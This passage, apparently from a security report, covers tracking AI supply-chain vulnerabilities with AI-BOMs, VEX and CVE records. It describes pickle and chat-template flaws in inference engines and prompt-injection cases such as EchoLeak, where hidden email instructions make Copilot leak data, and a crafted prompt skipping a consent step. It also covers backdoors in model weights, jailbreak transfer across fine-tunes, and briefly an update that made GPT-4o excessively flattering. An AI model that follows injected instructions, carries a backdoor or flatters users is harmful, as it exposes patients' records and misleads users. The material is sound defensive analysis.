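A hospital that sorted its alerts by severity would look first at the Mooncake flaw, which it can safely ignore, and then at the PyTorch flaw.

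A deployment can be correctly marked "not affected" by the PyTorch flaw and still be in more danger than one that is affected. The advisory describes a flaw that occurs with `weights_only=True`, so an author who reads it literally, or an automated tool, could mark a program that calls `torch.load` with `weights_only=False` as "not affected". But `weights_only=False` gives no protection against code hidden in a file, which is why people used `weights_only=True`. The hospital needs its own rule against opening untrusted pickle files, because no CVE will cover every case.

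Suppliers' statements can be hard to check. Red Hat has determined that the PyTorch flaw affects none of its currently supported products, but notes in *CVE-2025-32434* that further analysis may change this. It gives no reason there for its conclusion, so customers have to take it on trust. The hospital can't use the conclusion if it installed PyTorch from the public Python repository.

### Protective settings that fail

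The PyTorch flaw was in the setting that a VEX author would have cited as protection. Settings in vLLM have failed in the same way several times. With PyNcclPipe, vLLM ignored the address that the operator gave in `--kv-ip` and listened on every network interface. Another setting, `trust_remote_code=False`, should stop vLLM from running Python code that comes with a model. GCVE's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a type of model configuration that made vLLM download and run such code anyway. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) records a later flaw with the same effect.

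| Setting | Flaw | Releases with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| `weights_only=True` | CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier |
| `--kv-ip` | CVE-2025-47277 | vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 |
| `trust_remote_code=False` | CVE-2025-66448 | vLLM before 0.11.1 |
| `trust_remote_code=False` | CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 |

The last two ranges overlap, so a deployer that moved to 0.11.1 to make the setting work again still had a version in which it could fail.

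This also matters for old statements. Suppose the hospital marked an earlier alert "inline mitigations already exist" because it loaded files with `weights_only=True`. That statement became false in April 2025, although the hospital had changed nothing. VEX has no field that links a statement to the setting it depends on. The hospital can work around this by naming the setting in the impact statement, so that staff can search for every claim that relied on it.

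### Copied code

In all of these cases the AI-BOM at least contained the defective package. In November 2025 the firm Oligo Security described a flaw that such lists could not trace, because developers had copied the flawed code from one project to another. Its researchers first noticed the flaw in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, which received messages through ZeroMQ, a library that programs use to exchange data. The receiving function used pickle to unpack whatever arrived, and Llama Stack didn't check who had sent it. They then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and SGLang, another open-source inference engine. Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve had the flaw too.

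The evidence for copying is strong in two cases. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo's examples don't show that vLLM or NVIDIA took code from Meta, although The Hacker News (2025) traces the whole family of flaws back to Meta's Llama Stack. The function is a standard convenience, so several teams could have made the same mistake independently.

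By November 2025 the position was as follows, with release numbers from CybersecAsia:

| Project | Identifier for this flaw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Repaired in 0.0.41 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A safe engine became the default; the old V0 engine kept the flaw |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Repaired in 0.18.2 |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Repaired |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
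| Sarathi-Serve | None | No repair |

If a deployer was running SGLang in May 2025, when Oligo disclosed the vLLM flaw, its SBOM would list SGLang and its dependencies, but not vLLM. A search for vLLM would find nothing, and the deployer would wrongly conclude that the disclosure didn't concern it. The only record of the inheritance was a comment at the top of a source file. The same difficulty arises with `base-8b`.

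CISA suggests listing copied code as though it were a local copy of the original project, which would put vLLM on SGLang's bill of materials. The deployer would then get an alert, but following its advice to upgrade vLLM would not fix SGLang's copy. CycloneDX's pedigree field or an SPDX `descendantOf` link would describe the origin more accurately. Either way, a developer has to write the entry, and those most likely to do so already leave comments like SGLang's.

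Deployers can already do a cruder search for every product that lists `pyzmq`, the Python package for ZeroMQ, because the flawed code needs it. Most of the results will probably be harmless, since the flaw is in how a project uses the package. Searching for pickle as well doesn't narrow the list, because pickle comes with Python. A hospital with a few dozen products could check the results by hand.

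Oligo sells a product that monitors running software for the use of pickle to unpack ZeroMQ messages. Such a tool could find copies of the flawed code that no list mentions, but only Oligo has reported how well its product works. The firm also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet and says some clearly belonged to production inference servers. It didn't report how many of them ran the flawed code.

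### SGLang in 2026

The pattern reappeared in March 2026, when CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosures, published two flaws in SGLang. In both, SGLang unpacked ZeroMQ messages with pickle and without authentication. CVE-2026-3059 affects a deployment only if the operator has enabled multimodal generation, and CVE-2026-3060 only if the operator has enabled a feature that splits part of the model's work across machines. Orca Security, whose researcher reported the flaws, notes that the severity score of 9.8 applies only when the optional feature is active. CERT/CC lists SGLang 0.5.10 as the fixed release.

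Nobody has shown that SGLang's developers copied these files from another project, so the flaws repeat the 2025 pattern but don't prove further copying. Orca counted more than 20 uses of the unpacking function in SGLang. Some of them presumably read only trusted data, but each one that doesn't could get its own CVE. A later CERT/CC note described three more SGLang flaws, including another of this type in the scheduler. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described CVE-2026-14890, again in an optional feature. No patch existed when CERT/CC published it, and the setting that allows pickle messages was still on by default, although the maintainers had begun to replace pickle. A deployer that upgraded to 0.5.10 in the spring had addressed two CVEs, but SGLang still used pickle unsafely elsewhere.

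The public records for these flaws are also unreliable for matching. GCVE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) reproduces the official CVE record, which CERT/CC maintains. The record lists only version 0.5.10 as affected, but CERT/CC describes that version in its own note as the repaired release. CERT/CC updated the record and the note within three minutes of each other on 7 April. A scanner that relied on this field alone would flag the repaired release and not 0.5.9.

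The records for CVE-2026-5760, an SGLang flaw from April 2026, have a different fault. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760*, the official record, gives the affected version as `8f3097e`, a commit identifier that a program can't compare with a release number such as 0.5.9. CERT/CC reported that it had obtained no patch from the maintainers, while the security company Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists every version before 0.5.11 as affected, which implies that 0.5.11 contains a fix. A deployer would have to read all three to decide whether their version is affected.

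CERT/CC publishes its notes in CSAF, but one SGLang note by its analyst Christopher Cullen includes a warning that such notes primarily identify vendors rather than specific products. A valid CSAF file can therefore lack the detail needed for automatic matching.

### Malicious model files

CVE-2026-5760 is also a good example of a flaw that needs a malicious model file. CERT/CC explains that the harmful content sits in a GGUF file, a format often used to share quantised models like the hospital's. Besides the weights, a GGUF file can hold a chat template, a short text that sets out how to format a conversation for the model. SGLang rendered these templates without a sandbox, which would have limited what code in them could do. If an operator loaded a file with a malicious template, and a request then reached SGLang's reranking function, the attacker's code ran on the server. A document assistant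 might well use reranking, which sorts documents by their relevance to a question.

The weights in such a file can be ordinary, and whether the file does harm depends on the engine that opens it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that llama_cpp_python had a flaw of the same class in 2024 and that vLLM's developers fixed one in late 2025. All three projects used the Jinja2 template library, which would appear on an SBOM, but the fault was in how they used it.

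The hospital therefore has to check for both the vulnerable package and any malicious file. The CVE identifies the weakness in SGLang, so the hospital can search its AI-BOM for that package. The CVE doesn't identify any malicious file, so somebody has to find the file and circulate its hash before the hospital can look for it.

SHA-256, the usual method, reads every byte of a file and produces a 64-character hash. Changing one letter changes the hash completely. The hash of `hello` begins with 2cf24dba, and that of `Hello` with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is extremely strong evidence that the hospital has the file in question, whatever its name and wherever it came from.

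A hash mismatch is very weak evidence that a model does not share the original's flaw. Re-saving the weights with another program can change their order or the file's header, even if every number stays the same. Splitting one large file into several gives several new hashes. Converting from safetensors to GGUF rearranges the whole file, and quantisation changes the numbers themselves. The person who quantised the hospital's model may have unknowingly copied a malicious template from the original, and the hashes would still differ.

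Whoever writes an AI-BOM also has to decide which file to hash. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026), the model field holds the SHA-256 hash of either the model's own file or a copy exported to another format. Both are legitimate, but two AI-BOMs for the same model could then contain different hashes.

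A partial remedy is to hash only the weights, in a fixed order, and ignore the rest of the file. This hash would stay the same if the file were re-saved or split, but not if the model were quantised. It would also miss the CVE-2026-5760 case, because a file with a malicious template and unchanged weights would match the clean original. An AI-BOM that used such a hash would need a second one for the whole file.

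Hashes also can't detect changes to code stored outside the hashed files. In CVE-2025-66448, the model's configuration pointed to a remote repository, and vLLM fetched code from there. The hospital could hash every file it downloaded and find no change even after the repository's owner replaced the code. If the hospital's AI-BOM covers only the weights, it wouldn't record the configuration file with that pointer.

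Reading templates and configuration files is a reasonable way to check them. They are short enough for a person to inspect, unlike eight billion weights, and a hospital that adopts a few models a year could read them each time.

### Statements written by software

Several recent systems try to do the matching and the assessment automatically. The most developed that deal with AI-BOMs come from Radanliev and colleagues, in three papers from 2026. Their designs differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps, which would go like this for the Mooncake flaw:

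1. Before the assistant starts, a program lists the installed packages. It looks up each one in OSV and NVD by its PURL or its CPE, an older naming scheme for products. vLLM 0.7.3 falls in the affected range, so CVE-2025-32444 becomes a candidate.
2. While the assistant runs, the program records which modules Python imports and which models it loads.
3. A set of fixed rules compares the candidate with that record and with any restrictions on the environment. If `mooncake_pipe.py` never loaded, the rules can support "not affected".
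4. The program writes the result as a signed advisory, with the evidence.

The programs that *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* calls agents are rule-based modules that have narrow tasks and don't learn or set goals. This makes their decisions easier to audit than a language model's.

The PyTorch flaw is harder for this method. Practically every program that runs a model with PyTorch imports it, so a list of imports wouldn't show whether a program is exposed to the flaw. The system would have to record whether the program called `torch.load`, with which setting, and on whose file. Radanliev and colleagues also intercept model loading, so they could probably collect this, but somebody would still have to write a rule for that particular flaw because its condition is written in prose in the advisory, as in the Mooncake advisory.

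Execution evidence is also used only after a component has been matched to a known flaw. SGLang's copied file produced no match for the vLLM flaw, so the rules would have had nothing to assess. A wrong version in the CVE record would cause errors in the program as it would in any scanner. Radanliev and colleagues note that most components in automatically generated SBOMs can't be found in the CVE and national vulnerability databases. Some of those components may have no known flaws, but others are listed under a different name.

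Other programs could also interpret the two nonstandard statuses in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* inconsistently. One program could translate "Affected: Mitigated" as "affected" with a mitigation in the action statement, which keeps the alert visible. Another could translate it as "not affected" because an inline mitigation exists, which removes the alert. The extra label seems unnecessary, because CSAF, the format the system builds on, can already mark a product as affected and list a mitigation beside it.

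The evaluations don't yet show how accurate exploitability statements would be for a deployer like the hospital. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials* reports 96.2% precision in matching vulnerabilities, measured in a simulated research environment running a cancer-prediction workflow. The model was built with XGBoost, a decision-tree library, so the system was much simpler than a language model behind an inference engine with dozens of optional features. Precision also doesn't count the vulnerabilities the system missed. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* compares its system with ReproZip, SciUnit and ProvStore, which record how a computation was done so that others can repeat it. They aren't vulnerability scanners, so outperforming them is evidence of better record-keeping but shows very little about how well the system judges exploitability.

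The third paper, on the framework that generates CSAF advisories, does measure exploitability, and readers can check its results against each other. If its synthetic workloads contained 100 exploitable vulnerabilities, a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.96 would mean that the system found 92 of them and raised about four false alarms. If that is 42% fewer false alarms than plain matching against an SBOM, plain matching would have raised about seven.

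But if the 95% estimate the paper cites is right, 100 exploitable vulnerabilities would come with 1,900 false alarms. If the precision and the 42% describe the same set of findings, the synthetic workloads contained hardly any of the harmless alerts that VEX is meant to remove. A 42% cut in 1,900 false alarms would still leave about 1,100. The effect in a real deployment could be better or worse, since runtime evidence might dismiss harmless alerts more easily when there are more of them.

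The advisories are also reproducible, so replaying a recorded run gives the same answer. This is useful for audits, but a wrong rule will give the same wrong answer each time.

A more convincing test would use past framework advisories with known conditions, like the ones for Mooncake and `torch.load`. Researchers could install each affected version twice, once with the risky feature on and once with it off, and compare the system's verdicts with the maintainers'. The most important number would be how often the system wrote "not affected" for an installation with the feature on.

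## Can a model flaw be given an identifier and a version range?

The vLLM and PyTorch flaws each came with a CVE and a range of releases. A VEX statement likewise needs a named vulnerability and a product identified precisely enough to match. Some model flaws can get a CVE, but a useful version range is much harder to supply, because model developers seldom publish releases that repair earlier ones, and customers of a hosted model often can't tell which release they are using.

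### When a flaw in an AI product gets a CVE

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set out when authorised organisations should assign a CVE. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under this definition, an assistant that sends a patient's record to an outsider may have a vulnerability, but one that only answers medical questions badly does not.

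AI appears in the rules only once, in a ban on deciding about a CVE solely because of the type of technology. This neutrality dates from the 2024 revision, which the CVE Program (2024) summed up at a workshop as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" For models, the more important rules are general ones:

- Assigners should give a vulnerability a CVE whether or not a fix exists, so the lack of a repaired release is no obstacle.
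- Getting past a detection technique that is imperfect by nature should not count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Most filters for harmful requests or hidden instructions are imperfect in this way.
- A product that somebody has modified to make it malicious, for example with a backdoor, may count. General-purpose malicious code never does.
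- An assigner who still can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign the CVE.

The CVE Program has been working out how to apply such rules to AI since 2024. According to its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), its AI Working Group was still clarifying the programme's position that January. By October the group had a draft playbook covering prompt injection and bugs in how software loads models, and it told the board that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The security company Zafran reports in *No CVE, No Problem* the group's early view that a prompt injection that only defeats a filter would generally get no CVE, while one that causes a conventional security weakness could. The August 2026 revision clarified the rule on imperfect filters in a way consistent with that view.

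That revision added no separate rule for model behaviour. The programme's other AI work in 2026 has mostly concerned using AI to find flaws. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVEs to vulnerabilities they discover, and in July the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the growing number of such reports.

Two published CVEs show how prompt injection fits the existing system of identifiers and version ranges. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists CVE-2024-3303, which let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private issue from GitLab, a software development platform. It affects versions from 16.0 before 17.6.5, from 17.7 before 17.7.4, and from 17.8 before 17.8.2. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists CVE-2026-78379 in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where a crafted prompt could skip the step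 that asks for a person's consent and run Python code on the host. Version 0.8.5 fixes it. In both cases, the developers could publish a fixed release because they changed the software around the model, and the version ranges don't include which model the software called.

For the hospital, the rules would probably work out like this:

| Finding | Likely treatment | What a scanner could match |
|---|---|---|
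| A hidden line in a letter makes a vendor's assistant email a patient's record | A CVE for the assistant | The assistant's releases |
| A reworded request gets past a safety filter | Normally no CVE | Nothing |
| The model often follows instructions hidden in documents | Normally no CVE | Nothing |
| Somebody has planted a backdoor in `base-8b` | The assigner may give it a CVE | The model's repository, perhaps one commit |

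If the hospital had built the assistant itself, even a serious injection flaw in it would normally not get a CVE, because assigners should not give CVEs to products that were never publicly available. The hospital could still write a VEX statement for internal use, with its own identifier for the flaw.

### CWE-1427 is a class of weakness

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. CWE-502, for example, covers unsafe unpacking of untrusted data. The Mooncake flaw in vLLM, CVE-2025-32444, is a single case of that mistake in one product.

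Prompt injection has had its own entry, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", since version 4.16 of the catalogue. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and its history in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows that MITRE was still revising it in April 2026. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside text so that the model cannot tell the developer's instructions from that text. It therefore places the weakness in the product that builds the prompt, which agrees with the working group's view that most problems are in applications. Separate entries cover poor validation of a generative model's output (CWE-1426) and recognition systems that mishandle adversarial inputs (CWE-1039).

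A VEX statement can't use a CWE in place of a specific vulnerability. If the hospital wrote "not affected by CWE-1427", it would be claiming that no hidden instruction in any document could work on its assistant, and nobody could verify that. The CWE is more useful for research, because the hospital can search for CVEs labeled with it, see how similar products failed, and check its own assistant for the same mistakes. The hospital won't get an alert about a new attack unless someone assigns a CVE to a product on its list.

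### The dispute over identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. It compares attacks on models with blind SQL injection, where an attacker sends crafted queries through a vulnerable application and extracts data one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault. NVIDIA argues that a model under attack likewise does what it learned to do, and that the application has failed to control access, detect malicious queries or filter the output.

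NVIDIA argues that a model should get a CVE only if it has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and if the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and repair it. It thinks almost no cases meet both conditions, because model theft by repeated querying, training data leaks and adversarial inputs affect models in general.

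The comparison with databases works well for theft by repeated querying, which an application can limit, but less well for prompt injection. Databases offer developers a reliable way to keep data separate from commands, so a developer who doesn't use it has made a mistake. Language models take in instructions and documents as one stream of text, and developers have no equally reliable way to separate them. Developers can limit the damage from an injection, for instance by removing the model's email tool, but they can't remove the model's susceptibility.

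The CVE rules on shared functionality depend on the same point. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functionality, each gets its own CVE if a secure way of using it exists, and they all share one if not. Someone who believes that no application can safely give a language model untrusted text could argue for a single CVE covering every such application. That CVE would match nearly every assistant on the market and produce a permanent alert.

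Giving each model its own CVE for prompt injection would also be impractical. Erfan and colleagues studied popular Hugging Face models, roughly 82,000 of which are for text generation. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) reports that the whole programme produced 46,959 records over the previous year. At that rate, one CVE for each of these text-generation models would take up about 21 months of the programme's output, and every record would describe much the same weakness.

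StackAware, a company that advises on AI risk, raises the problem of noise in its podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, a reply to a CISA post that recommended something like the CVE system for models. StackAware also objects that AI systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. That objection seems weaker, because some ordinary vulnerabilities get CVEs even though they depend on timing and attempts to exploit them succeed only rarely.

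Supporters of identifiers argue that model flaws need shared names. Zafran points out that if each researcher describes a case of data poisoning differently, others will find it harder to write detections, develop mitigations or set deadlines. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* recommends bringing standards for AI vulnerabilities into the CVE Program and other frameworks that organisations already trust. Both companies sell security products and would gain from having more flaws to detect, but CVE itself exists because of the need for common names.

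NVIDIA describes CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but the CVE Program wants identifiers assigned even when there is no fix. The program also advises assigners to disclose a vulnerability and give it a CVE if people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk. A backdoor in `base-8b` meets that condition, because everyone running a derived model would have to decide whether to keep using it.

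NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberate poisoning, which it accepts can produce a reproducible, trackable backdoor in a specific set of weights, although it would often prefer to handle such cases through supply-chain checks. The two sides therefore have some common ground. A CVE makes sense for a backdoor in identifiable weights, but not for the general tendency of language models to follow instructions in their input.

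Even a backdoor might not get a CVE, since the rule permits assigning one but doesn't require it. A supplier that is an authorised assigner has the first opportunity to assign one, and if the flaw is already public, it has 72 hours to respond before others step in. If the supplier assigns no CVEs itself, a researcher can apply to MITRE, the assigner of last resort. MITRE prioritises vulnerabilities that it can identify cost-effectively and whose identification best serves the public interest, so a backdoor in a little-used fine-tune may never get an identifier.

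CISA told US federal agencies, in guidance updated in August 2026, that the CVE programme is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities and that some are excluded from getting identifiers (quoted in *Policy Pulse*, 2026, a newsletter on disclosure policy). A hospital that finds no CVE for its model has therefore learned very little about the model.

### Other databases and report forms

Several projects record AI flaws outside the CVE system. The AI Incident Database collects reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and names the organisations alleged to have developed and deployed the system. The reports are useful for learning what goes wrong, but an entry usually doesn't identify a model file. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems, and OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications lists categories of risk, so both are closer to CWE than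 to CVE.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the nearest equivalent to a CVE list for models. It assigns its own identifiers to flaws and publishes structured records that can name the affected model. A program can read these records, but matching on a name such as "Base 8B" is unreliable for the same reasons as matching libraries by name. The hospital could compare the model names in AVID with the models and ancestors in its AI-BOM and check likely matches by hand.

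Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report for AI flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They were concerned that outside researchers who find a flaw in a general-purpose AI system have no settled way to report it and may face legal risk for trying. They made three proposals:

1. Researchers should use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of conduct.
2. Providers should run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action.
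3. The field should build shared infrastructure for passing a report to every provider it concerns, because the same attack often works on several companies' models.

The form covers the system and version, a description of the flaw, the policy it violates, and estimates of how serious and how common it is. Estimating how common a flaw is suits models well, since an attack may succeed on some attempts and fail on others. The proposal for sharing reports would also help the hospital, because a report about `base-8b` might currently reach its developer but nobody further along the chain.

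But the form is for people who investigate flaws. A triage team can work with "Base 8B, downloaded in March", but a scanner needs a PURL or a hash. None of these projects appears to publish a feed that pairs behavioural flaws with PURLs and version ranges, so scanners have no reliable data to check an AI-BOM against.

CVE records are better suited to matching but also have gaps. Version 5.2.0 of the CVE record format allows a PURL for each affected product, but the PURL is optional, must accompany another way of identifying the product, and can't include a version, which goes in a separate field. At the 2025 workshop, a Cisco engineer who tracks the quality of CVE records reported that software identifiers lagged behind fields such as severity scores. Even if the backdoor in `base-8b` had a CVE, the hospital's search would depend on whether someone had filled in the PURL field.

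### Version ranges for open weights

Suppose the assigner does fill it in. The part of the CVE record that identifies the affected product could look like this:

```json
{
  "vendor": "example-lab",
  "product": "base-8b",
  "packageURL": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-8b",
  "defaultStatus": "affected"
}
```

The last line marks every version as affected unless the record lists an exception. This is valid for a flaw that every release shares, and the hospital's jq search for ancestors could use the PURL directly. But the record lists no version the hospital could move to, and every product descended from the model stays on the list indefinitely.

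If the developer uploads repaired weights to the same repository, the assigner can list that commit as unaffected. But the next edit to the model's description page would create a commit that isn't on the list of exceptions, so a scanner would report the repaired weights as affected. Listing only the affected commits would cause the opposite error, because an edit made to the page before the repair would create an affected commit that the record doesn't mention.

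New model releases also don't replace old ones in the way that vLLM 0.8.5 replaces 0.8.4. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, but Llama 3.3 only at 70 billion. A company running the 3-billion-parameter model on a small device can't upgrade to 3.3. The version numbers show the release order, but not which model a given user should move to.

Retraining causes a further difficulty because it changes many behaviours at once. Suppose the developer of `base-8b` trains a new release to resist hidden instructions. In a test with 100 letters containing such instructions, the old release follows them in 40 letters and the new one in four. The new release is much less vulnerable to them, but the record has to list it as either affected or unaffected. Even if it had followed none, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence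 level. The new release might also answer some medical questions worse, so the hospital would have to repeat its clinical tests before switching.

The CVE rules count flaws separately if developers can fix them independently. Two bugs in different functions of vLLM clearly qualify, but two unwanted behaviours of a model may depend on the same weights, so training one away may weaken or strengthen the other. An assigner would struggle to decide whether to issue one CVE or two. The rules advise issuing one if in doubt, which is simpler, but the next release may improve only some of the behaviours that the record covers.

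Even a perfect record of the original model won't cover every renamed copy, because a CVE assigner can't realistically list them all. Finding the hospital's file therefore still depends on its lineage entry. Removing the original doesn't remove the copies. In April 2024 Microsoft withdrew its open-weight model WizardLM-2 shortly after release because the company had missed a required test for toxic output, but others had already downloaded and re-uploaded the weights. A deployer with one of those copies would see no change in its version number and might never learn of the withdrawal.

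CVE assigners must not issue several identifiers for products that share the same vulnerable code, so an assigner could treat all copies of a model with the same weights as one product with one CVE. It is less clear whether a fine-tuned or quantised model still shares "code" with its base. The rules favour separate CVEs when the assigner is uncertain, so a single backdoor could get a different identifier in each derived model that someone reports.

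### Version ranges for hosted models

In Deployment B, the hospital can identify the model only by the name it sends to the provider with each request. Many providers offer both a general name, which points to whichever model they currently recommend, and names that identify dated snapshots. For instance, OpenAI's `gpt-4o` pointed to the 13 May 2024 snapshot until that October, when OpenAI moved it to the 6 August snapshot.

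The hospital should therefore use a dated snapshot if its provider offers one, and put that full name in the AI-BOM. If it has to use the general name, it can log the model name returned with each answer, since some providers give the exact snapshot there. The log would record which model was in use on a given day, which a static AI-BOM can't.

A snapshot's name doesn't cover everything that affects how the model behaves. The provider may also filter the input and output, add its own instructions to the prompt, or change the software that serves the model, and it can alter any of these at any time without changing the snapshot. If the provider loosened a filter that had been blocking hidden instructions, the hospital's AI-BOM would look the same but its assistant would be easier to attack. The name of a consumer product is even less informative. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT,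 found that it had become excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days, all under the same model name.

The provider also stops serving each snapshot after its retirement date, so the hospital has to move to a newer model by then, whether or not it has finished testing. Retirement makes past problems harder to investigate too. If the assistant leaks a record in May and the provider retires the snapshot in June, the hospital can't repeat the attack in July to see whether the model was at fault.

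The provider could publish a hash of the weights, but customers could not check whether the model answering their requests matched it.

CISA's 2026 minimum elements apply to cloud services, and they let an SBOM author mark a version as unknown if the producer doesn't supply one. A valid entry for the model in Deployment B could therefore contain little more than a name and a producer. CISA also expects a new SBOM for every software update, but recognises that cloud software changes so often that this could overwhelm both provider and customer. It suggests that the precise specifications cloud operators already write for the software they deploy may make up for this, and that providers could supply snapshots of the current state through an API that customers can query.

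This second idea would suit hosted models well. A provider could return the snapshot, the version of its filters and the date of the last change, and the hospital could store them with its logs. CISA doesn't specify these fields, and leaves possible extra elements for cloud services to future work.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, the identifier for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security, who named the flaw EchoLeak, found that an attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential information into a web address, which the employee's browser then loaded without the employee clicking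 anything.

Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3, repaired it on its own servers, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The attack closely resembles the letter with the hidden line in Deployment B. Microsoft's CVE names the application, not the model behind it. The repair closed this route out of Copilot but didn't make language models any better at ignoring instructions in an email.

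Customers had no release number to compare, so a scanner that matched only the product's name would report the flaw for every Copilot customer, before and after the repair. The CVE rules reduce this problem by requiring the tag `exclusively-hosted-service` on records that cover only hosted products. A deployer's software can use the tag to keep such alerts out of the upgrade queue. The rules also allow records to identify affected products by date, which is probably the best substitute for a version range when only one copy of the service exists. A date would help a customer decide which logs to search for signs of an attack.

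Microsoft has published CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services since 2024, even when customers have nothing to install. Other providers may not publish them. The CVE Program recommends disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or others need to act, but a provider that has already repaired its service may decide neither applies. If the provider in Deployment B repaired a flaw like this one without announcing it, the hospital would have no identifier to search for and no reason to check whether anyone had used the flaw to take patients' records.

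## Do derived models inherit a base model's weaknesses?

Derived models often inherit weaknesses from their base models, but knowing the base model helps predict some weaknesses more than others. If somebody has planted a backdoor in `base-8b`, the hospital's quantised fine-tune may still have it, while an unrelated model almost certainly doesn't. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, often work on unrelated models too, so knowing the base model helps much less in predicting them. Fine-tuning and quantisation can also introduce weaknesses that the base model didn't have.

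### Jailbreaks after fine-tuning

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *One Leak Away*. They fine-tuned eight chat models from five families (Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan) separately on five datasets of general instructions, coding or maths, producing 40 derived models. They then generated jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests on the base models and tried them on the fine-tuned versions. Their main measure, the transfer success rate, is the share of requests for which the same prompt worked on both the base model and the fine-tuned one.

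Without full access to the fine-tuned models, a widely used automated method had an average success rate ranging from 9.4% against fine-tunes of Llama 2 13B to 39.6% against those of Baichuan 2. These rates were between a third and just over half of what the same method achieved with full access. Tan and colleagues' own method, which looks for jailbreaks likely to survive fine-tuning, reached 62.6% to 89.0%. It learned from other fine-tunes of the same base model but had no access to the one under attack.

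Harmful requests without a jailbreak almost never worked on the base models or the fine-tuned ones, so a hospital that tested only such requests would have found nothing wrong.

Later processing removed little of the weakness. For fine-tunes on one of the datasets, the rate was 62–83% at the usual 16-bit precision, 62–86% at 8 bits and 57–82% at 4 bits. Further safety training with human feedback lowered the rate to 54–76%. The hospital's `medical-8b-q4` is a 4-bit copy of a fine-tune, so quantisation has probably not protected it from jailbreaks that work on `base-8b`. Tan and colleagues also found rates of 52–64% for two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They fine-tuned those only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so inheritance is less surprising in that case.

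The attacker in this study knows which base model the target came from. An AI-BOM with a lineage entry supplies that information, so the hospital has a reason to keep the file off its public website and share it only with people who need it.

### Is the parent a better guide than any other model?

Tan and colleagues also tried each base model's jailbreaks on fine-tunes of the other seven. Jailbreaks usually worked best on the base model's own fine-tunes. The exception was Qwen-7B-chat, whose jailbreaks worked better on a DeepSeek fine-tune than on its own. Many unrelated combinations still had success rates above 60%. Llama 2 13B's jailbreaks transferred unusually badly, but they still worked about 37% of the time on unrelated fine-tunes, compared with 62% on its own.

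Similarity between models seems to explain shared jailbreak weaknesses better than descent does. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 adversarial prompts ten times each on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured similarity by checking whether the same harmless prompts were close together in both models' internal representations. They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another, for all 380 ordered pairs. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. A lineage entry is therefore useful partly because it is easily obtained evidence of similarity, though a deployer with both sets of weights could measure similarity directly.

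A shared brand name is weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than a recorded parent model. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found very similar vulnerability profiles among OpenAI's GPT models and among Google's Gemini models. Llama 2's 7B and 13B versions were also alike, but Llama 3 8B was more vulnerable than either. A deployer that searched its AI-BOMs for "Llama" would therefore group models that differ in vulnerability.

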